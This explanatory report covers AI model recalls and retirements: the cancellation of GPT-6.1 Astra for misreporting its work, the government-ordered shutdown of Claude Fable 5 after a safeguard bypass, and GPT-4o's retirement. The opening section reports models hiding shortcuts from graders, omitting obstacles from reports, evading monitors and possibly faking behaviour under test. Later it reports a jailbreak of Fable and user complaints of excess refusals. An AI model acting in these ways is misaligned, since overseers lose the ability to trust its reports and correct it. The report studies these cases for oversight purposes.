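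Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though the runs compared were small. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

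### How to check that a retrained model is repaired

Google's accident is a reason to check what a model did before checking what it wrote. To test for the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra, a tester can delete a file that the task requires and see whether the final report mentions that it is missing. The tester already knows the file is missing, so the result does not depend on the model admitting it. It is also sensible to keep some tests out of training, because Google's run in effect rewarded the model for avoiding words that an engineer might have counted.

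Reading a model's reasoning is still useful, but it is less reliable with OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When told to evade OpenAI's monitors, GPT-6 Astra sometimes succeeded, even while carrying out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that GPT-6 Astra broke safety rules less often overall. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring.

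Another difficulty is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, raised the concern that GPT-6 Astra might be faking good behaviour to pass. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests. Mowshowitz therefore argues that its unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests have become more misleading while the models have become more capable. The worry is reasonable, but detecting a test does not prove that a model behaves worse outside one.

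A company can investigate this by comparing tests with real use. OpenAI already monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. If a new model omits obstacles in 1% of test tasks but in 5% of similar real ones, the company should not trust the tests. However, it can make this comparison only after release, when mistakes have more serious consequences.

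### Whether the process worked

Pearl credits OpenAI for not shipping a faulty product, and there is a good case for this view. In May 2025, after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch, and in this case they did. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to release the model anyway, since it was better at something customers want and the company's developer conference was only days away. OpenAI also gave an interview about what had gone wrong.

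The less favourable reading is that OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests, judged the results and could have decided differently. Nobody outside the company had to approve or reject GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas a government ordered another company's model, Claude Fable 5, off the market. The decision also came in a month when OpenAI was under pressure over its agents and its chief executive had publicly called for slower AI development. These circumstances made cancelling a model easier to defend than it might be in a quieter month with a competitor ahead.

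Both readings treat the cancellation as a good decision, and it probably was. They differ on whether anyone should rely on OpenAI to make the same decision again, and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra does not settle that. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported its work, then seven weeks later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles. The second fault may have been much milder, and the instructions in Codex may have been enough to justify the release. If OpenAI had published its required scores before testing either model, outsiders could have checked this.

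## Claude Fable 5, switched off worldwide by a government order

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which people were already using, whereas OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra by choice. Anthropic released Fable on June 9, received the order on the afternoon of June 12, and had cut off every user worldwide by about 10 p.m. that day. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic restored the model the next day with a stricter safety classifier.

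The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 is the strongest evidence so far that a company can shut down a hosted frontier model within hours. It is less useful for understanding how to repair one, because Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether anything was wrong with the model.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. Mythos 5, which is extremely good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, went to a small number of trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to prevent people from using those skills.

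That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

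An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. But a source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, and did not explain the threat. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a formal order from the Commerce Department, which threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

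Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, timed the shutdown with a script that sent Fable a greeting through the API about once a minute. Fable last answered just before 9:58 p.m. and was unavailable at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Anthropic had posted the suspension on its status page by 8:50 p.m., according to the copy in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic probably spent some of the time arguing with officials, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still talking to them after they had told the company about the export rules.

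The shutdown was much faster than OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, partly because a company can withdraw a model by refusing requests that name it, without loading other weights. Its other models then receive extra traffic, but the company can run them on the chips that ran the withdrawn one.

### Why an order about foreign nationals reached everyone

The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either version to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever that person was. It did not forbid Americans in the United States from using Fable. Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The order therefore also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

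Websites can estimate which country a user is in, and Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries. But an IP address does not show a user's nationality. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Business customers would have been even harder to sort. Suppose an American insurer has built Fable into a tool that 900 employees use to summarise claims. Anthropic sees requests from the insurer's account, but not who typed each one or what citizenship they hold. The insurer may not have citizenship records its software can check either. Blocking an American by mistake would have lost Anthropic only a little revenue, but admitting a foreigner might have broken the law, so shutting everyone out was the only clearly safe option that evening.

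With more time, the Commerce Department narrowed its order. Its second letter, sent on June 26, let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government had approved organisations instead of asking Anthropic to check individuals. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos this way, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable remained restricted until June 30.

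### Cloud platforms, gateways and Opus 4.8

Many customers reached Fable through other companies, which also had to act. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced at 9:26 p.m. on June 12 that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable across Copilot, its set of coding assistants, and apologised for the disruption.

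Gateway services let developers reach many companies' models through one connection. Vercel, which runs one, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" Fable would return. Netlify, another gateway, posted a notice early on Saturday that requests to Fable were failing. These companies could warn their customers and offer other models, but they could not keep Fable running.

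The order did not affect Anthropic's other models. Customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, which made the shutdown far less disruptive than it might have been. Anthropic did not switch API requests to it automatically. Willison's script received an error message that Fable was not available, with a recommendation to use Opus 4.8 instead. Programs that used Fable stopped working until somebody changed them, unless their developers had already listed a backup model.

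Returning an error was probably better than quietly substituting a model that customers had not chosen, but it left them with work to do. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes that work. A company had to find every tool that might call Fable, including tools that automatically adopted the newest model and tools that called Fable under another name. Before switching to Opus 4.8, it might also need to check its promises to customers, its rules on handling data and any industry requirement to validate a new model. The furniture shop with the refund problem could do all this in an afternoon, but a bank might need weeks.

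Security teams had more reason to complain, because Opus 4.8 was a poor substitute for Mythos if Mythos was as good at finding hidden flaws as Anthropic said. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), more than 100 technology and security executives told the government that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". The shutdown took more than two weeks out of what Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, described as a limited time for companies to find their own weaknesses before attackers learned to make full use of frontier AI.

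### Whether anything was wrong with the model

The two sides disputed whether Fable was at fault but agreed on the outline of Amazon's finding. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, using prompts of a kind its safeguards were supposed to block. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited. Anthropic mentioned only that Fable had identified vulnerabilities in its June 12 statement, then included the code in its June 30 account.

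The government argued that Anthropic had released an unusually dangerous model and then refused to take a warning about it seriously. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. A senior official quoted by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

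Officials were worried about more than Amazon's report. One told Axios that no other model reached the level that made Mythos a threat to national security. If that was right, a small hole in Fable's safeguards mattered more than the same hole in another model's, because somebody might be able to widen it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes another concern, that people in China had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out.

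Anthropic replied that the technique gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. It tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, even the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over "a narrow potential jailbreak". It argued that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models, since nobody knew how to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

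Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

Anthropic has the better argument about the report itself. It named the models it had compared, so others with the report could repeat the test, whereas Anthropic says the government's letter contained no specific details of the concern. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable that week, and a more determined attacker might have got more. Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no special ability rests largely on its own review. Some support comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. CAISI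 tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the decision to Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call." Some observers suspected another motive, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order.

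Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable that led to a harmful result. The government believed there was a risk, but the shutdown may not have stopped any actual harm.

### A new classifier in front of the same model

Anthropic's repair was an improved safety classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Anthropic's products tell the user and send the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic did not report retraining the main model, and *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) told Vercel's customers that the restored model was the same one they had used in June.

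A safety classifier has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that look very similar. A programmer may ask why a login page crashes on long passwords in order to fix it, and an attacker may ask the same question to find a way in. Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Somebody who gets slightly past the classifier should then reach only the harmless requests in that margin. Fable launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic believes Amazon's technique reached only requests within it.

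The new classifier blocks more of these borderline requests, so it also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Even an accurate classifier will mostly stop innocent people if attacks are rare. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are attacks, $r$ the share of attacks that the classifier blocks, and $f$ the share of innocent requests that it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked requests that are innocent is

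$\dfrac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + rp}$

Suppose that one coding request in 10,000 is an attack, and that the classifier blocks 99% of attacks and 1% of innocent requests. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 innocent requests, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are innocent. Halving the false alarms would lower that share only to about 98%. These figures are invented, except for the 99% of attacks blocked, which is close to Anthropic's figure for this one technique.

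For most users, a false alarm means a somewhat worse answer. A business, however, has to test its tool with both Fable and Opus 4.8, because the tool may now get answers from either. Zheng recommended that developers list other models for the gateway to try whenever Anthropic refused a request to Fable.

*Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days some users complained of worse performance, more restrictions on coding, and refusals to answer basic biology questions. The coding complaints fit what Anthropic had announced. The biology refusals are harder to attribute to the new classifier, because it targeted cybersecurity and Fable had restricted some biology questions from the start.

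The safeguards also reduce customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable's prompts and answers for 30 days, even for businesses whose data it would otherwise not keep, because some misuse can be detected only by looking at many requests together.

The classifier blocks the behaviour but does not remove it from the model, so the behaviour would return if the classifier were taken away. This was intentional, because Mythos 5 runs on the same weights and its customers want it for its ability to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic could have tried to train that ability out of Fable alone, but this would probably have made Fable worse at ordinary debugging, which also depends on noticing what is wrong with a program. Adding a classifier was also much quicker than retraining. Fable was back less than 19 days after the shutdown, including the time spent on negotiations, while OpenAI took 100 days after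 its rollback to release a model trained to be less sycophantic.

A classifier that blocks a known technique may still miss a new one. Government officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. The officials settled for the classifier and a closer working relationship with Anthropic, which agreed to give the government earlier access to its most capable new models and to report significant jailbreaks quickly.

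Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale measures how much more the technique lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily other people could find the technique. The first measure would have been very useful on June 12. If weaker models can do the same thing, as Anthropic says, Amazon's technique would score low on it.

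### Who can order a model off the market

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Kessler told Congress that, unlike a licence application, such a letter does not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. This let the government act within a day of Jassy's call, but gave fewer people a chance to object.

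According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter relied on two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm notes that these grounds had never before been used to impose a worldwide licence requirement covering every foreign person.

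The hardest legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. When a person in Toronto asks Fable something, the weights stay in a data centre and the person receives only the answer. The Commerce Department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

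Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best possible reply, which is that access might amount to handing over the technology. A foreign company that asks enough questions can train its own model on the answers and so copy some of the original's abilities, a process known as distillation. The essay finds this reply unconvincing because a skilled programmer can similarly work backward from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison seems fair, though distilling a model may be easier than the essay assumes.

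Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later. Even an order on weak legal ground can work, because a company that ignores it risks prosecution long before a court decides whether the order was legal. Anthropic complied within hours while publicly disagreeing. Kessler said in July that other companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not voluntarily share their models before release.

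Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 93 allows it to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can remove a model only from the European market. A provider could comply by blocking users there, which is much easier than checking nationalities, so a European order need not cause a worldwide shutdown.

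Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December 2026. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would avoid some recalls because disputes over a model would happen before its release.

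Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. The Next Web reported in October that a draft bill the company had circulated in Congress would require the government to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amazon's report on Fable would almost certainly not have met that standard.

### What a three-day-old model can show

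The technical part of the shutdown should work just as well on a model that has been in use for a year. The provider can still refuse requests for the model and ask its cloud partners to do the same.

The effect on customers would be very different. Fable's users on June 12 had been working with other models until Tuesday of that week. They still had their old prompts and knew what to expect from Opus 4.8. Many businesses had not started using Fable. GitHub was still introducing it gradually, and its business customers could not use it until an administrator enabled it.

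After a year, a company might have rewritten its prompts for Fable, trained its staff on how it behaves and given it work that no older model could do. Some older models might no longer be available. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives June 9, 2027 as the earliest retirement date and promises a "legacy" period of at least six months. That period is a more realistic guide to how long customers need to replace a model they depend on than the few hours they got in June. Pinning a version would not have helped them, because the order covered the model itself.

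Anthropic and government officials would probably also take longer to decide about an older model. Anthropic resisted for most of a day over a model that had earned it three days' revenue, and it would have far more to lose with a year-old one. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company now warns investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business. Officials might hesitate too if hospitals and banks were using the model, unless the danger was much clearer than it was with Fable.

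The order also left Opus 4.8 available, so Anthropic's customers could switch to it. If the government had decided that the danger came from something all Claude models shared, it might have included Opus 4.8, and customers would have had to move to another company's model that night or do without one.

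## The two retirements of GPT-4o

Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, before most of them could have come to depend on it. GPT-4o, by contrast, had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it from the app on August 7, 2025. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, and has not brought it back. Neither removal seems to have been technically difficult, but both were hard on people who had built working routines, and in many cases something like a friendship, around the model.

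### Removed, restored and removed again

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days from GPT-4o's release in May 2024 to its retirement from ordinary use in ChatGPT. OpenAI first removed the model when it launched GPT-5. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. When OpenAI restored the model, Altman assured users that they would get ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026).

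In late September 2025, after GPT-4o had returned, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through a conversation if it turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. This patch kept GPT-4o out of some of the conversations where its faults could do the most harm, but many people had wanted it back for those same conversations.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had better personalities and more settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people.

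The 0.1% figure makes the group look smaller than it was. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so most of the users counted in the total could not have chosen it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The figure also leaves out anyone who used GPT-4o once or twice a week.

Subscribers had 15 days' notice. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking its promise of "plenty of notice", which seems fair. Businesses and universities had more time. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, they could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with its own instructions. OpenAI then automatically moved those custom GPTs to the closest newer model, whether or not anyone had tested them with it.

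OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 was one of the two models OpenAI had just recommended to people who missed GPT-4o, so anyone who had switched to it in February had to switch again.

### What happened in the API

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it kept the model in the API, but not the version that ChatGPT users knew. The API offered GPT-4o under several names, one of which, chatgpt-4o-latest, pointed to the version then running in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company gave notice of that name's removal on November 18, 2025 and removed it on February 17, 2026. The headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* was therefore too broad, because dated versions from August and November 2024 stayed available.

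In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to add the improvements in ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o to a dated API version. According to Wu, it had not done so by August 2026. A ChatGPT user who moved to the API in late February 2026 could get GPT-4o as it was in November 2024, but not the version they had used the week before.

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would also shut down the dated versions on January 14, 2027, and recommended GPT-6 Luna instead. It gave three months' notice, although its policy promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. It cited neither reason in the announcement. OpenAI gave the full six months for GPT-5, which it will shut down on December 11. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, but they have to ask OpenAI's sales team.

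### Why people objected

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studies the first protest through 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts on X from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained.

About 27% of the posts described an attachment to GPT-4o, about 13% described a practical dependence on it, and about 6% described both. One person who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss a huge blow. Another had given the model a name and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Most posts fitted none of the ten themes, presumably often because they were too short to explain anything.

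Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing the choice between models made demands in the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The difference came mostly from 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced", 16 of which also talked about rights. Sixteen posts is very few, and a few persistent people could have written them, since the whole collection came from only 381 accounts. Lai treats the pattern as suggestive. It is plausible, though, because people who can still pick the old model have much less to protest about, even if the new one disappoints them.

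Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, made by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu defined the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to sort the posts into them. OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4o mini, on January 14, 2027, after which the analysis will be difficult to repeat exactly.

OpenAI's handling of the matter and whether users could trust it was the main subject of 15.3% of the posts that were clear enough to classify, slightly more than the 14.9% about people's experiences with the model. Only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. Wu then looked at the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and allowed up to two reasons for each:

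| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal help and a shared history of working together | 11.4% |

In both studies, attachment came up at least twice as often as practical help, but this does not mean that most of GPT-4o's users felt attached to it. Even if every account in Wu's study belonged to a daily user, together they would make up only about 6% of Fortune's figure of 100,000 people, and a campaign hashtag attracts those who care most. A business whose product had stopped working would be more likely to email OpenAI than to post under #keep4o.

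### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many protesters described the newer models as cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness and panic attacks. Each script had ten messages, which they sent to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini with the same system prompt and settings. They ran each conversation five times with each model. Another language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six measures.

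Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. If the models did not differ, a spread at least that wide would turn up by chance about 11% of the time, so this is not convincing evidence of a difference. But the average score for recognising that someone was in danger rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

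The averages don't show a serious failure by GPT-4o in one conversation, in which a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm was in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the danger dropped to 3.6 in the second and third messages, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

Keeman and Keeman think people preferred GPT-4o because it was less consistent. Users would have remembered its best replies, while people in a crisis were in no position to notice that it had missed the danger. This explanation is speculative. The empathy scores of o4-mini varied even more, but nobody mounted a comparable campaign to save it. Keeman and Keeman reply that few people chatted with o4-mini, which is reasonable but makes the theory hard to test.

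There are also good reasons not to dismiss the users. The subscribers who objected in early 2026 were comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2, but the study tested neither GPT-5.2 nor the full GPT-5. All three models it tested had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better one to stand out. One researcher's company owns the scoring system, and nobody has yet compared the system's scores with those of human clinicians. The test also ran through the API, without months of shared history in ChatGPT's memory. The study is fairly good evidence that the newer models can write an empathetic reply, but weaker evidence that they felt the same to someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year.

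### Pinned versions and names that move

Unlike ChatGPT's users, businesses can protect themselves from model changes by using pinned versions such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A program that calls a name such as chatgpt-4o-latest instead gets whichever version OpenAI has assigned to that name.

Google offers both kinds. It recommends that most finished products use a specific stable model, which "usually" does not change. It also has "latest" names, such as gemini-flash-latest, which it switches to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. A moving name saves a developer from having to change the program, but the program's behaviour can then change on a day the developer did not choose, as it did on the day the furniture shop's refund trouble began.

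A pinned version only postpones the change. The three companies differ considerably in how long they postpone it:

| Company | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, sometimes two weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on June 11, 2026, shutdown on December 11 |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on November 23, 2026, retirement on January 22, 2027 |
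| Google | Two weeks for previews; for stable models, a date that it announces once the next stable version is out | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image: retirement moved from October 2, 2026 to March 15, 2027 |

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gave users of Claude Opus 3 more than six months' notice in 2025, but every notice in 2026 has been for 60 to 62 days. Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after its release. For example, a customer who started using Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 knows that it should remain available until at least November 9, 2027.

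Google's schedule is harder to plan around. As of May 2026, Google Cloud's *Model versions* said Google would block new access to a stable model one month before retiring it. A Google representative quoted in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* said the company had limited its 2.5 models to existing users. A customer in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* found that one Google service listed a retirement date of October 20, 2026 for a model and another listed none. Google has also moved dates in customers' favour, as Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show for the image model in the table.

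The same model can also have different retirement dates on different companies' clouds. Anthropic's 60-day notice period does not apply on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon sets its own schedule.

Customers who have trained their own variant of a model lose more, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the original. From January 6, 2027, eight days before it shuts down GPT-4o, OpenAI will also stop letting existing fine-tuning customers start new training jobs on its self-serve platform. A business with a fine-tuned GPT-4o will therefore have to train a model elsewhere or get the same behaviour from a newer model, mostly by writing a better prompt.

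### Why a good prompt can fail on the next model

Developers mostly write prompts by trial and error. Suppose the furniture shop's old model often failed to apply the 30-day limit on refunds, so a developer put the rule in the prompt three times in capital letters. A newer model that follows instructions more closely might refuse to discuss refunds at all, even with a customer whose sofa arrived yesterday. The prompt worked by compensating for a weakness in the old model that the new one may not have.

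Keeman and Keeman's test measured this kind of change, since every model received the same prompt and messages. A newer model can be better on average but worse at what a particular customer needs. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64, so a developer who required at least 9 would have approved only GPT-4o. The same developer would have had good reason to prefer the newer model for recognising a crisis.

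Developers have reported similar problems elsewhere. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, one who tried OpenAI's suggested replacements reported more refusals and less varied writing. The post is weak evidence because another user replied that it contained several false statements.

Some settings stop working as well. One common setting, the temperature, controls how adventurous a model is when it picks the next token. The model gives each candidate token a score, and the chance of picking token $i$ is

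$p_i = \dfrac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$

where $z_i$ is the token's score and $T$ is the temperature. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99% of the time at 0.2. A business that copies order numbers out of emails would want a low temperature, so that the same email nearly always gives the same result.

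Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. The company suggests guiding the model with the prompt instead. Developers can ask for consistent answers in a prompt, but they can't directly control those probabilities that way. Google's newest Gemini 4 models also reject an older setting that capped how much a model could reason before answering. These failures are easy to find because the program stops on its first request, whereas a change in how often the model refuses, or in what advice it gives, produces no error message.

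The best way to find such changes is to run representative requests through both models before switching, as OpenAI recommends. Suppose the furniture shop replays 1,000 old conversations, of which the old model handled 950 properly and the new one handles 960. The new model may have fixed 40 old failures and introduced 30 new ones. At 20,000 conversations a day, about 600 customers a day would have a problem the shop did not have before. Somebody has to read those 30 conversations, change the prompt and run all 1,000 again, because the change may break something else.

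### A migration that stalled at the border

Sometimes a developer can't begin that testing. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* is a question to Google from a company with a wellness app for families. The company used Gemini 2.5 Flash through Google's Canadian data centres because its users' private data had to stay in Canada. Google told the company that the model would enter a stage called Extended Lifecycle Access in October 2026, and the company wanted to switch models before then. But it found the recommended replacements ran only in the United States, in the European Union or on a global service that could process data anywhere.

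Even with a perfectly rewritten prompt, the company had no replacement model to send it to until November 9, when Google made Gemini 3.8 Flash available in Canada with processing inside the country, according to Google Cloud. Only then could the company compare the two models on its own conversations, adjust the prompt and move its users over. For an app like this, the comparison should include conversations with people in distress, because Keeman and Keeman found some of the largest differences between models there.

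In November, Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, again only on the American, European and global services, so the company may have the same problem when Google retires Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rules about where a model may run also constrain other customers, including governments that keep models inside secure networks, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

### Why companies retire old models

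Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones, and Google gave much the same reason for limiting its 2.5 models. OpenAI told developers in an email, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, that it wanted to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models.

The capacity argument depends on how many people still use a model. Its weights fill the memory of several chips whether one person or thousands use it, so an unpopular model costs more per answer. But GPT-4o was not that unpopular. If 100,000 people each sent it 20 messages a day, it would have received about 23 messages a second, enough to keep some machines fairly busy. If they each paid $20 a month, they brought in $2 million a month. Many would have subscribed without GPT-4o, and OpenAI could probably have earned more by using scarce chips for something else, but the cost of computing is unlikely to have been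 the only reason for retiring the model.

A less obvious reason to retire an old model is the work of maintaining it. When OpenAI changes ChatGPT's memory, safety instructions or tools, it has to test the change with every model it still offers. It also has to decide whether to repair faults in the old ones. This work takes time from people who could be working on the next model. OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o partly to focus on the models most people use.

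OpenAI had identified less "emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, although in January it did not give safety as a reason for the retirement. A pinned version keeps the old model's faults as well as its strengths. Any business that built a support service on a pinned version of GPT-4o has probably kept its tendency to miss signs that a user is in crisis, while ChatGPT's users have moved to models that are better at detecting them.

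### What keeping the weights changes

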